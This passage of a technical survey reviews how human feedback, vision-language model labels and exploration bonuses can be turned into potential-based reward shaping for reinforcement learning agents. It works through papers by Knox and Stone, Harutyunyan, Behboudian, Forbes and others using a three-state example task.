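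The static version is potential-based, and a real person gave the demonstrations. But Suay and colleagues give no special rule for the potential at the end of an episode. A later section explains why this matters.

### Preferences

Comparing two things is often easier than scoring them. In the usual method, a person compares two short clips, and a model learns a score r that explains the choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

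P(i preferred to j) = exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))].

Clips are a doubtful source for a potential, though. If people judge clips the way Knox and colleagues argue they do, the model learns something close to the optimal advantage, which can't show that B is a better state than A because its highest value is 0 in every state. If people instead add up the reward in each clip, the model learns a reward for each step, which isn't a value for the same reason that a reward recovered from demonstrations isn't. A designer who wants a potential should ask people to compare states, for instance by showing them two pictures and asking which is closer to the goal.

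Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, put the same question to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input. A simulated robot arm has to do tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. The task reward is 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position, and 0 otherwise.

Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience. For each pair, the vision-language model receives a short description of the goal, such as "Open the microwave door", and answers that the first image is closer to it, that the second is, or that there is no difference. The program trains r on these labels and sets

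Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)),

with Φ = 0 in terminal states. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After each update, the program recalculates the extra rewards for all stored moves.

The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward for reaching the goal, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, recommends. If Φ(B) were 12 in the three-state task, going to G would earn 10 − 12 = −2. The optimal policy would be the same, but an agent whose estimates all start at 0 would rate its first success below actions it had never tried.

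With the same rule, the potential in the three-state task could be at most 9. Suppose correct labels give potentials of 2.7 at A and 6.3 at B. Moving from A to B then earns 2.97 and waiting at A earns −0.27, so the reward immediately favors the correct action. If the labels are reversed, the potentials swap, and moving earns −3.87 while waiting earns −0.63. An agent that looks only one step ahead would wait. But the optimal action values at A are 2.7 for moving and 1.8 for waiting. Their difference is still 0.9, as in the original task, so an agent that keeps exploring can still find the goal.

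This tolerance matters because the labels were often wrong. Müller and Kudenko used small models that run on a single graphics processor, and checked their labels against the true distances to the goal. Always choosing the same image would be right 49.5% of the time. The labels were right 60% to 75% of the time in the three kitchen tasks, and 48% to 59% of the time in the four simpler tabletop tasks. In the tabletop tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

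In the five tasks with labels better than chance, agents with this potential learned faster than agents with the task reward alone. In the two tasks with labels at about chance level, opening a drawer and opening a door, they learned slightly faster. Müller and Kudenko also trained agents with r added directly to the task reward. These agents did about as well as those with the potential in two of the five tasks, but in the other three the added reward interfered with learning. In the button task, agents with the potential also did better than agents with a hand-designed reward that used exact positions, which the agent's labels didn't contain. Each result is an average of only five runs.

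To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a formula that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate, and repeated the door task 20 times at each level. Accuracy of 60% or more sped up learning. Agents given mostly wrong labels tended to do worse than the unshaped agents early on, but even agents whose labels were always wrong eventually learned the task and overtook the unshaped ones. They suggest that the wrong labels may have made the agents explore more.

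The added reward has the form of a difference of potentials, but the potential changes during training, so the 1999 theorem alone doesn't cover it. People wrote the goal descriptions but gave no other feedback. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a potential can tolerate bad labels, but not that people would give better labels.

### A model of human reward

A designer may already have a model of human reward, such as TAMER's Ĥ(s, a). Of the eight ways to combine such a model with a task reward that Knox and Stone tested in 2010, the eighth turns it into a potential by taking the highest prediction in each state:

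Φ(s) = max over a of Ĥ(s, a).

Whether this produces a useful potential depends on what the trainer's rewards mean. The table shows the results for four trainers in the three-state task, with the correct discount factor and a weight of 1.

| What the trainer gives | Φ(A) | Φ(B) | Extra reward for waiting at A | Extra reward for moving to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for moving from A to B | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
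| +1 for each correct action | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Optimal advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal action values | 9 | 10 | −0.9 | 0 |

Only the trainer who reports action values gives helpful guidance, and in that case Φ is the ideal potential. The trainer who praises the move from A to B makes A look better than B, because the praise for leaving A counts towards A. This potential at first steers the agent away from the praised action.

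Knox and Stone tested the eight methods on the Mountain Car task, using models from two trainers. Method 8 had the least influence, though it gave a small improvement with the better trainer's model. They take this to suggest that human reward indicates which action is better in a given state but gives little information about which states are better. That interpretation fits the second and third rows of the table, and counts against their later comparison of human reward to a noisy action value. Alternatively, they note, the trainers may have adapted their feedback to the TAMER agents they had been teaching, which only compare actions within a state.

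There is also a mistake in the formula as printed, which adds

constant × [Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)]

and leaves out the discount factor, which the guarantee requires, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) also notes. With the trainer who reports perfect action values, circling forever then beats finishing once the constant is above about 1.06.

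The omission makes no difference if γ = 1. Knox and Stone tuned γ along with the learning algorithm's other settings, so it may have been 1 and their agents unaffected. But with γ = 1, the 1999 theorem requires every policy to reach a final state eventually, and Knox and Stone note that some policies in Mountain Car never do. The published method, which used feedback from real people, is therefore best read as an attempt at potential-based shaping that doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions.

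### Why feedback on actions does not fit

The extra reward from a state potential depends only on the agent's state before and after an action. Two actions that take the agent from the same state to the same next state get the same extra reward, even if the trainer praised one and criticised the other. When the next states differ, one action can get more extra reward only if its next state has a higher potential, which also affects every other route to that state.

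*Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The rule "go left when the pole is leaning left" is useful and easy to state, but it doesn't rank any states. A potential on state–action pairs could store the rule by assigning 1 to every action that follows it and 0 to the rest. But an agent that follows the rule twice in a row moves between two pairs that both have a potential of 1, so its shaping reward is γ − 1, or −0.1 at γ = 0.9. When Brys and colleagues used this kind of potential to transfer a policy from an earlier task, it did worse than the conversion described in the next section.

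*FRESH*, by Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2020), shows that much of the useful feedback in a large task can concern actions. Their agents learned the Atari games Bowling and Skiing from images of the screen. A person watched recordings of the agent's play and marked actions, and sometimes states, as good or bad. The person could also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. The researchers started with 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, and collected more every 30 episodes.

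A neural network learned to predict the labels. It had ten separate outputs for actions and ten for states, each trained on a different random sample of the labels, and the program ignored predictions on which they disagreed too much. The combined reward was

task reward + 0.2 × (1 if the action is the predicted best) + 0.1 × (1 if the next state is predicted to be good).

This is a weighted sum with constant weights, and neither added term is a difference of potentials. Xiao and colleagues knew that such rewards can make an agent loop, so they subtracted a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed between steps. They report that this worked well in their experiments, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. In the three-state task, the penalty would apply to an agent that waits at A but not to one that circles between A and B.

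In Bowling, the agents averaged 187 points over five runs with different human feedback, about 21% more than a human expert. Double DQN, a standard deep learning method, scored 70.5. In Skiing, the agents matched the expert's score of −4,400. These scores show that the agents learned good policies, but not whether the policies were optimal for the games, because the added reward stays in place throughout.

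Xiao and colleagues then repeated the Bowling experiment with each kind of label alone. Agents with only action labels did almost as well as agents with both kinds, but agents with only state labels never reached a high score. This is some evidence against relying on state potentials, but not a direct test, because the agents received a fixed bonus in every good state instead of the difference in potential between one state and the next.

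Xiao and colleagues suggest turning the network's output into a potential as future work, because that would solve the problem of loops. In the poster *Reward Shaping for Guiding Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao explains that *FRESH* used another form because suitable potentials may not be available when there are very many states and actions. The state labels would be simple to convert, since the predicted probability that a state is good could serve as Φ. The action labels, which were more useful in Bowling, cannot be converted as directly.

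## Converting arbitrary human reward into potential form

A potential defined only on states can't represent the judgement that an action was right. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) therefore starts with the reward instead of the potential. A person gives reward in whatever form is convenient, and the program searches for a potential that would have produced it. This method, dynamic potential-based advice, was meant to reproduce the advice and preserve the optimal policy, but these aims conflict. Later conversions, designed for exploration bonuses, preserve the optimal policy by giving up exact reproduction of the reward.

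### A potential learned from negated advice

An action's value is its reward plus γ times the next value, so the reward equals the value minus γ times the next value. Shaping adds γ times the next potential minus the current potential, which is the same difference with the sign reversed. The method therefore uses the action value of the negated advice as the potential, so that the shaping reward equals the advice.

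The agent doesn't know those values in advance, so it learns them along with the task. Write H(s, a) for the advice, with its weight already included. The agent takes action a in state s, reaches s′ and chooses its next action a′. The program then computes the error in its current potential,

error = −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

and adds β × error to Φ(s, a), where β is a learning rate. The agent receives the task reward plus

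F = γΦ_new(s′, a′) − Φ_old(s, a).

This is look-ahead advice with a potential that changes over time. Suppose H is 3 for moving from A to B and 0 for everything else, and the agent goes straight to G. Once the potential has settled, it produces these rewards:

| Move | Advice | Potential | F, if the agent then heads for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 0 | −2.7 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2.7 = 0 |
| A to B | 3 | −3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
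| B to A | 0 | −2.7 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2.7 = 0 |
| B to G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shaping reward matches the advice on every move if the transitions and the agent's choices are deterministic. Otherwise it matches only on average, and a single reward is higher when the next state and action turn out better than expected. The agent must also learn the potential faster than its main action values for the potential to keep up with the changing policy.

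Harutyunyan and colleagues then summed F over time. In their proof, every term cancels except −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. They concluded that if Φ starts at 0, this term is also 0, so the agent can use its learned values without the correction that look-ahead advice normally needs.

### Two tests with good advice

The first experiment was a small version of the bicycle problem. An agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal and a limit of 10,000 steps per episode. The advice was +1 for every move right or down. The researchers ran each method 50 times, with 100 episodes per run and a discount factor of 0.99.

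The agent that received the advice directly got worse over time because it found a loop that earned advice and stopped pursuing the goal. The agent with the converted advice learned much faster than one with no advice. The comparison left out a simple potential on states, the sum of the two coordinates, because it uses a different kind of knowledge. According to the paper, this potential does better at the beginning because the agent doesn't have to learn it.

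The second experiment used Cart Pole, with up to 10,000 steps per episode and advice of +0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps per episode, first with the best discount factor for each method and then with 0.8 for all of them.

| Method | Last tenth of training, best γ | All of training, best γ | Last tenth of training, γ = 0.8 |
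|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 3,122 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,821 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 8,618 | 3,963 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 8,292 | 3,745 |
| Dynamic potential-based advice | 9,982 | 9,181 | 8,662 |

The converted advice did best in every column. Directly added advice did much better here than in the grid because a loop that prolongs the episode also helps the agent do the task. Adding advice directly still changes the optimal policy in principle, since an agent that keeps the pole perfectly upright earns no reward from the advice.

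These results show that the conversion can speed up learning, but they don't test whether it preserves the optimal policy. The advice was good in both tasks. In the cart task, the best discount factor for the converted advice was 0.4, at which a reward five steps away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one. An agent that discounts so heavily mostly follows the immediate advice and has little reason to look for profitable loops.

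### The potential that does not cancel

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote. The 2015 proof adds up the shaping rewards from the first step of training. An agent that chooses an action at a later step t can affect only the rewards from then on, and those add up to −Φ_t(s, a), the current potential. Its action values are therefore

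Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

Starting Φ at 0 removes the leftover only for the first action of training, because after that Φ moves away from 0 by different amounts for different actions. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials avoids this problem because its potential depends only on the state and the time, which makes the leftover the same for every action.

The error can also be seen without the proof. If F equals the advice on average, the agent maximizes the task reward plus the advice, just as if the advice had been added directly. In the three-state task, advice of 3 therefore has the same effect as plain praise at w = 3, which makes going back from B worth 10.8 and going to G worth only 10. As the agent starts to circle between A and B, the program relearns the potential for the new policy. The potential settles at −15.79 for moving from A to B and −14.21 for going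 back. The shaping reward is again 3 for every lap, so the agent keeps circling.

A better way of learning Φ would not fix this, because reward affects the optimal policy only through its average for each state and action. A conversion that reproduces the advice on average therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if adding the advice directly would also have done so.

By the same calculation, the successful agent in the 20 × 20 grid should have failed eventually. With the goal reward of 1 that Behboudian and colleagues give, the direct route earns about 32 in discounted advice and task reward, while moving right and left forever earns about 50. The agent may have succeeded because the potential had not settled within 100 episodes. The learning rate for the main action values also shrank throughout training, so the agent may have kept a good policy it learned early.

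In work covered in earlier sections, Suay and colleagues used this conversion for dynamic shaping in Mario, and Brys and colleagues used it to transfer a policy between tasks. Their measured scores remain valid, but the conversion doesn't guarantee that their agents' optimal policies were unchanged. Bahrpeyma now places the 2015 method among methods with no formal guarantee that still holds.

### Bad advice, and a correction that slows learning

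Behboudian and colleagues tested the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.3. A simulated adviser gave +1 for each move away from the goal. In results averaged over 50 runs, agents with dynamic potential-based advice never settled on the shortest route. Starting with more random moves (30% or 50% instead of 10%) didn't help.

The agent was pursuing the wrong objective, so more exploration couldn't have helped. On a square next to the goal, it gets a reward of 1 for finishing, which ends the episode. If it steps away instead, the adviser gives it a reward of 1 and it can still reach the goal later.

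The correction is the same as in look-ahead advice, except that it uses the current potential. The agent takes the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ_t(s, a). In the three-state task, this gives 10.8 − 2.7 = 8.1 for going back from B and 10 + 0 = 10 for going to G, which are the values under the task reward alone. In the 2 × 2 grid, the corrected agents learned the shortest route despite the bad advice.

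The researchers then reversed the advice so that it rewarded moves towards the goal. The corrected agents still found the shortest route, but they took longer than agents with no advice at all. The formulas show why. Each step changes the corrected value, Q′ + Φ, by

α × (ordinary error under the task reward) + β × (error in Φ),

where α is the learning rate for the main action values. With α alone, this is ordinary learning from the task reward. The advice enters only through the error in Φ, where it has a minus sign, so praise lowers the corrected value of the praised action until Φ has settled.

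The next table shows this for an agent that starts with all values at 0, makes repeated trips from A to G, and receives advice of 3 for moving to B. The learning rates are α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, which worked best for the corrected method with good advice in the 2 × 2 grid.

| After trip | Value of moving to B, no advice | Q′ with advice | Φ | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
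| 2 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.57 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.10 | −0.81 | 0.29 |

The agent hasn't tried waiting at A, so that action still has a value of 0. Without advice, after two trips, moving to B looks better than waiting. With good advice and the correction, this takes three trips, and after the first two, an agent that picks the action with the highest value would wait.

Ordinary look-ahead advice does help, because recommended actions have a positive potential from the start, which gives them an early advantage. Here, their potential starts at 0 and becomes negative. Behboudian and colleagues therefore abandoned the conversion and proposed using the advice only to choose actions, and gradually reducing its influence to zero.

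### Taking the bonus back at the end

Later conversions came from work on exploration bonuses, which are rewards that a program gives an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic motivation. Like human reward, they normally aren't potential differences, and they can distract the agent from its task.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert a bonus with very little computation. The agent receives the bonus as usual on every step but the last. On the last step of an episode of N steps, the program takes everything back, adjusted for discounting:

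F′ = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

Suppose someone gives praise of 3 for each move from A to B. An agent that goes straight to G receives 3 on its first move and 10 − 3/0.9 = 6.67 on its second. Its return is 3 + 0.9 × 6.67 = 9, the same as under the task reward alone. An agent that makes one extra lap receives the praise twice, and the program deducts 7.45 at the end. Its return is 7.29, also the same as under the task reward alone.

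This is a difference of potentials. Before the end of the episode, the potential is minus the discounted total of all bonuses still to come. The difference between two successive potentials is then the current bonus, which the program already has, so it doesn't have to calculate the potential. At any step, the leftover depends only on the bonuses the agent has already received. At B, for instance, the leftover is 3.33 whether the agent goes to G or turns back.

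The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later and that every episode end. The three-state task doesn't meet the second condition, because an agent that circles forever never reaches the deduction and keeps all its praise. With a time limit, the deduction would cancel the praise when time ran out.

The large deduction at the end can also mislead the agent during training. If most bonuses are positive, the agent may learn that states near the end of an episode, usually including the goal, are bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore offer a normalized version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the expected deduction is zero.

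They tested both versions in Cliff Walking, where the agent must walk along a cliff edge to a goal without falling. The bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching states where one neural network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network. Over ten runs, agents with the plain bonus or the unnormalized conversion didn't reach the goal. Agents with the normalized conversion performed as well as agents with no bonus.

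The unnormalized conversion preserves the optimal policy, as the normalized one does, but this did not ensure that the agent learned that policy. On a longer grid, the normalized conversion gave significantly higher returns than no bonus, but no method learned a stable route in the time available.

### Choosing when to take it back

Generalized reward matching, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), lets the designer choose when the program takes each bonus back:

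F′_t = F_t − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) F_i, summed over i = 0, 1, …, t.

Here m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the program takes back at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program can't take back a bonus before the agent receives it. As before, episodes must end and no bonus may depend on later actions. The paper proves that this family covers every potential difference that meets its condition for preserving the optimal policies.

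The simplest useful choice is to take each bonus back after a fixed number of steps, D, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 1 and praise of 3, the agent receives 3 for moving from A to B and loses 3/0.9 = 3.33 on its next move, wherever it goes. This is the repair from the section on admissibility, so the agent no longer gains by circling, even without a time limit.

Forbes and colleagues compared different delays in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a constant divided by the number of times the agent had visited its current position in that episode.

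They varied the constant and the discount factor to control how often the bonus changed the optimal policy. With a constant of 0.025 and γ = 0.99, for example, delaying the goal by one step would reduce its value from 1 to 0.99. At γ = 0.995, the setting in the table, the value falls only to 0.995, so an agent one step from the goal gains by waiting on a square it has visited up to three times.

| Reward | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average steps per episode afterwards |
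|---|---|---|
| No bonus | never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end, normalized | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Taken back at the end | never | 634.7 |
| Taken back after 10 steps, normalized | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Taken back after 1 step, normalized | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

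For the agents that never converged, the last column gives the average at the end of training. Agents learned fastest with a delay of 10 steps, and their routes were nearly the shortest. If the bonus is taken back after one step, the agent can learn too early that it is worthless in the long run, whereas waiting until the end of the episode leaves the agent pursuing it for longer. In an easier setting, where the bonus seldom changed the optimal policy, agents learned faster with the plain bonus than with the normalized end-of-episode version, but their routes were slightly longer.

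### Praise for actions and the agent's memory

With a delayed deduction, the human can praise one of two actions that lead to the same state without praising the other, which a potential on states doesn't allow. The deduction then depends on how the agent reached that state, so Bahrpeyma's warning about potentials that depend on more than the state also applies.

The warning matters for simple learners. Suppose the three-state task has a second route from A to B with a reward of −1, and someone mistakenly gives the agent 3 points of praise for taking it. With D = 1, the agent receives −1 + 3 = 2 on that route and loses 3.33 on its next move. Finishing by the second route is therefore worth 2 + 0.9 × 6.67 = 8, while finishing by the original route, which has no penalty, is still worth 9.

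A Q-learning agent that keeps one value per action at B estimates the same future value v after either route. It therefore rates the worse route, which gives an immediate reward of 2, at 2 + 0.9v and the better route, which gives none, at 0.9v. It will prefer the worse route whatever v is. The agent can avoid this mistake if its state includes the amount still to be subtracted from its reward, or if it learns from complete returns. The DoorKey agents had a network layer with memory, which may have helped in the same way.

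### Changing only the rewards that would change a decision

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that checks each extra reward as the agent learns and changes the reward only if it would alter which actions look best.

The agent keeps separate value estimates for the two rewards. Write V_R and Q_R for the state and action values of its current policy under the task reward alone, and V_F for the state value under the extra reward alone. The program adds a correction to F:

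- if Q_R < V_R, it adds min(0, V_R − Q_R + V_F − γV_F(s′) − F − ε);
- if Q_R ≥ V_R, it adds max(0, V_R − Q_R + V_F − γV_F(s′) − F).

Here ε is a very small positive number. The upper line covers actions worse for the task than the current policy. If the extra reward makes such an action look at least as good as the policy, the correction lowers its value to just below the policy's. The lower line covers actions at least as good for the task as the policy, and raises the value of any that the extra reward has made look worse.

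Take the praise of 3 again, and an agent that goes straight to G. Going back from B has a task value of 8.1, compared with 10 for the policy. The upper line gives

10 − 8.1 + 0 − 0.9 × 3 − 0 − ε = −0.8 − ε.

The 0.8 is how far going back exceeded the safe limit at w = 3 in the earlier check. After the correction, going back is worth just under 10, so going to G is again the best choice. The program does not change the other three rewards in the task, and the agent keeps its praise for moving to B.

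The correction is weaker if the agent is already circling. Its policy then has a task value of 0 at B, and circling from there earns 14.21 in praise. The lower line raises the value of going to G from 10 to 14.21, which only matches circling. But once the agent sometimes goes to G, the task value of its policy rises above that of going back, so the upper line applies. The proof therefore assumes that training never settles on a policy like circling, which does worse than a small variation as soon as the agent mixes the two. The proof doesn't require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions.

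The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent can play for a long time without scoring. All the agents used the RND bonus. Those trained with the bonus subtracted at the end of the episode never scored, though the researchers ran each version only once. The cause was the division by γᴺ⁻¹, which makes the amount subtracted for early bonuses enormous in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, for example, the program would subtract about 23,000 times the value of a bonus given 1,000 steps earlier.

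Even with a delay of one step, the best delay found, agents scored significantly lower than agents with the plain bonus (p = 0.009 with normalization and 0.031 without). All three versions of the new method had higher average scores than the plain bonus. The difference was significant for a version that phased in the correction during training (p = 0.038, with 20 runs per method). It starts with the plain bonus, while the value estimates are still poor, so the full protection applies only at the end of training.

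### Use with human feedback

No experiment in the papers that introduced or tested these four conversions used live human feedback. Programs supplied the advice in the 2015 and 2020 papers, and the later work used visit counts and RND. Suay and colleagues came closest by using dynamic potential-based advice with recorded human demonstrations. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review, which doesn't claim to be exhaustive, includes no method that adds live, changing human feedback to a task reward during training. The interactive methods it covers either replace the task reward or use the feedback to guide the policy.

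Harutyunyan and colleagues left human advice for future work because a potential may not converge if the advice is inconsistent. The methods that take rewards back need only the rewards the agent has received, so they can handle a trainer who changes their mind.

Delayed feedback, which TAMER spreads over several recent actions, is harder to handle. If the trainer was reacting to the last action, the reward for the earlier actions depends on what the agent did later, which violates a condition of both methods. A fixed model of human reward, such as Ĥ(s, a), avoids this because its predictions depend only on the current state and action.

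The 2025 method has no such condition, but it treats praise and criticism differently before the agent has found any task reward. If all the task values are still 0, every action looks equally good for the task. The lower line of the correction then raises the value of any action that the trainer's feedback has made look worse than the current policy. Criticism of that action therefore has no effect until the agent learns that the action is also bad for the task, but praise still works.

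## Fading the human reward out, or using it only to choose actions

A human reward that isn't a difference of potentials can still guide an agent without changing the optimal policy if its influence ends before training does. The designer can shrink the weight w in R + wH towards zero. Or the agent can learn from the task reward alone and use the human reward only to decide which actions to try.

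### Shrinking the weight

In a task with finitely many states and actions, every bounded human reward is admissible below some positive weight, so a designer who shrinks the weight towards zero will eventually reach a safe one without calculating the limit. In their Mountain Car experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode, which halves it about every 34 episodes and leaves 0.004% of it after 500. At that rate, in the three-state task, where the limit for praising the move from A to B is about 2.11, a weight of 3 becomes safe after 18 episodes and a weight of 100 after 191.

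This schedule works only if episodes end. If an agent circles between A and B forever, the episode never ends and the weight stays at 3. A time limit fixes this, as do occasional random moves, which eventually take the agent to G.

The agent also has to unlearn what it learned while the weight was high. Suppose it has accurate values for circling at w = 3, and the weight then drops to zero. Its estimate is 14.21 for going back from B and 10 for going to G. If the program fully updates every estimate once per round, the estimate for going back falls below 10 within a few rounds. At γ = 0.99 it takes about 270 rounds. With no discounting it would never fall, because each update only copies one estimate in the loop to another. A penalty for each step, like the −1 in Mountain Car, would lower them.

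With discounting, Q-learning converges to the task's true values if the weight on the human reward goes to zero, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates don't shrink so fast that the estimates get stuck. The speed of the decay doesn't change this eventual result. In a run of fixed length, however, a fast decay can remove the guidance before the agent has found the goal, and a slow one can leave too little time to unlearn the human reward's effect on the estimates.

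### Influencing only the choice of action

In action biasing, the agent takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + wĤ(s, a),

where Ĥ is a model of human reward, such as TAMER's. The program updates Q from the task reward alone, so praise never enters the learned values and can't build up from lap to lap.

Suppose Ĥ is 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for everything else. At the start, when all Q-values are 0, this praise sends the agent to B. Once the agent has learned the true values, it compares 10 for going from B to G with 8.1 for going back, and the praise affects neither number. The agent goes to G even at a weight of 1,000, whereas the same praise added to the reward causes circling above a weight of 2.11. A trainer who praises every action equally has no influence, because the praise raises every option by the same amount. Feedback that correctly reports action values is safe here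 at any weight, although it was unsafe above a weight of about 0.13 when added to the reward.

Bad advice can still mislead the agent while the weight is high. If Ĥ is 1 for going back from B, the agent prefers that action whenever 8.1 + w is greater than 10, so w has to fall below 1.9. Q-learning can learn the right values even before then, provided the agent sometimes tries going to G. Sarsa instead estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its biased choices and random moves. For Sarsa's values to become optimal, both the bias and the random moves must fade, but the agent must still keep trying every action.

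Control sharing is more abrupt. With probability p, the agent takes the action with the highest value under the human model Ĥ, and otherwise it chooses as usual. It learns from the task reward in both cases. While p is 1, the agent tries only the actions Ĥ scores highest, so p has to fall before the agent can find out whether other actions are better.

### Eight methods in Mountain Car

The 2010 experiments compared these two methods with six others. Knox and Stone used two finished models of human reward from the earlier TAMER study, one from the best of the 19 trainers and one from a trainer near the middle. Each method combined one of these fixed models with Sarsa for at least 30 runs of 500 episodes.

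The researchers used two versions of Sarsa. In the optimistic version, all action values started at 0, which is higher than any true value because each step gives a reward of −1. In the pessimistic version, they started at about −120, roughly the return of a good policy. Sarsa alone collected more reward with the optimistic start, so the table compares the methods, which used the pessimistic start, with optimistic Sarsa.

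| How the agent used Ĥ | Did the influence fade on a schedule? | Reward over all 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Added wĤ to the task reward | Yes | Better with both models |
| Used Ĥ as an extra input for estimating Q | No | Worse with both |
| Trained the initial Q-values to match Ĥ | No | Not consistently better |
| Added a constant times Ĥ to Q, in choices and updates (Q augmentation) | No | Better with both |
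| Offered the TAMER agent's choice as an extra action | No | Better with one model, much worse with the other |
| Action biasing | Yes | Best with both |
| Control sharing | Yes | Second best with both |
| Turned Ĥ into a potential on states | No | Little effect |

Only action biasing and control sharing collected more reward over the whole run than a TAMER agent using the better trainer's model. Their advantage was less clear in final performance. With the optimistic start, adding human reward to the task reward was the only method that consistently finished better than Sarsa alone.

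Knox and Stone also gave Sarsa 1,000 episodes to see whether it would catch up. In the last 100, it averaged −102.8 per episode with the optimistic start and −98.8 with the pessimistic one. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes were still ahead.

In the experiments, methods that influenced the agent gently and faded out smoothly tended to do well, while methods that changed the learner's inputs or starting values did badly. One possible reason is that the learning settings were tuned for Sarsa alone and then used for every method, so they may not have suited a changed learner.

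The starting values mattered because guidance can backfire when those values are too high. The agent tries the recommended action first, and experience lowers its value estimate. Untried actions keep their inflated estimates and so look better, although the human advised against them. With pessimistic starting values, a recommended action that turns out well ends up with a higher estimate than the others.

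Knox and Stone tested a single task with two human models. For each method with an adjustable parameter, they tried four to six values and reported the best. A designer with a new task wouldn't know which value to pick.

### A second task and a range of weights

In the 2012 follow-up, Knox and Stone retested the four successful methods: adding to the reward, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. They repeated the Mountain Car experiment with at least 40 runs and added cart pole, with runs of 150 episodes and a human model that one of the researchers had trained. They also reported results across a range of weights.

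Action biasing and control sharing, which use human reward only to choose actions, beat both Sarsa alone and the TAMER agents in both tasks, on total reward and on final performance. Q augmentation also beat them on both measures in cart pole, but by a significantly smaller margin. Adding human reward to the task reward made no significant difference in cart pole, even at its best weight. Action biasing and control sharing also did best in three other comparisons: results at the worst weight, the width of the useful range of weights, and whether one weight worked in both tasks.

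Knox and Stone attribute this to what each method changes. People usually add human reward to guide exploration, but the added reward guides it only indirectly, by "precariously tampering with the reward signal". Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from its own experience. Q augmentation combines parts of both approaches, and its results fell in between.

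Knox and Stone point out that, for learners that keep a table of values, Q augmentation is equivalent to look-ahead advice with Ĥ as the potential. It therefore preserves the task's optimal policy even if the weight on Ĥ stays constant, as long as the agent includes the potential when choosing actions. Its weaker results suggest that a method can preserve the optimal policy in theory and still interfere with learning.

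The evidence comes from two small control tasks and one learning algorithm. Knox and Stone mention that Sridharan found action biasing also helped in keepaway, a simulated football exercise. In that study, the weight rose when the human model and the agent's own values favoured the same actions.

### Feedback that arrives during learning

In the experiments so far, people finished training the model before the agent began learning from the task reward. If a person can step in at any time, a weight that only shrinks from the start doesn't work, because late feedback would have almost no effect.

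*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) compared action biasing with adding human reward to the task reward. Two of the researchers trained the agent in 120 live sessions. Each session began after 0, 20 or 60 episodes and lasted 10 episodes, and the agent kept learning until episode 500. The weight on the human reward rose in situations similar to those where the trainer had recently given feedback. Without more feedback, it fell to about a tenth of its value over 100 episodes.

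Action biasing beat Sarsa alone at all three starting points. Adding human reward also helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer stopped and took about 100 episodes to recover.

Knox and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way the agent updates one estimate from another. During training, the added praise mainly affects the actions that received it. Later updates pass it back to earlier states and add it up over future steps, as if it were task reward. Since Mountain Car has no discounting, distant praise counts in full. Action biasing uses only the prediction for the current action, which is equivalent to giving human reward a discount factor of 0. The maximum weight was 10 for added reward and 100 for action biasing, which could explain part of the difference in results, but the method with the larger weight did better.

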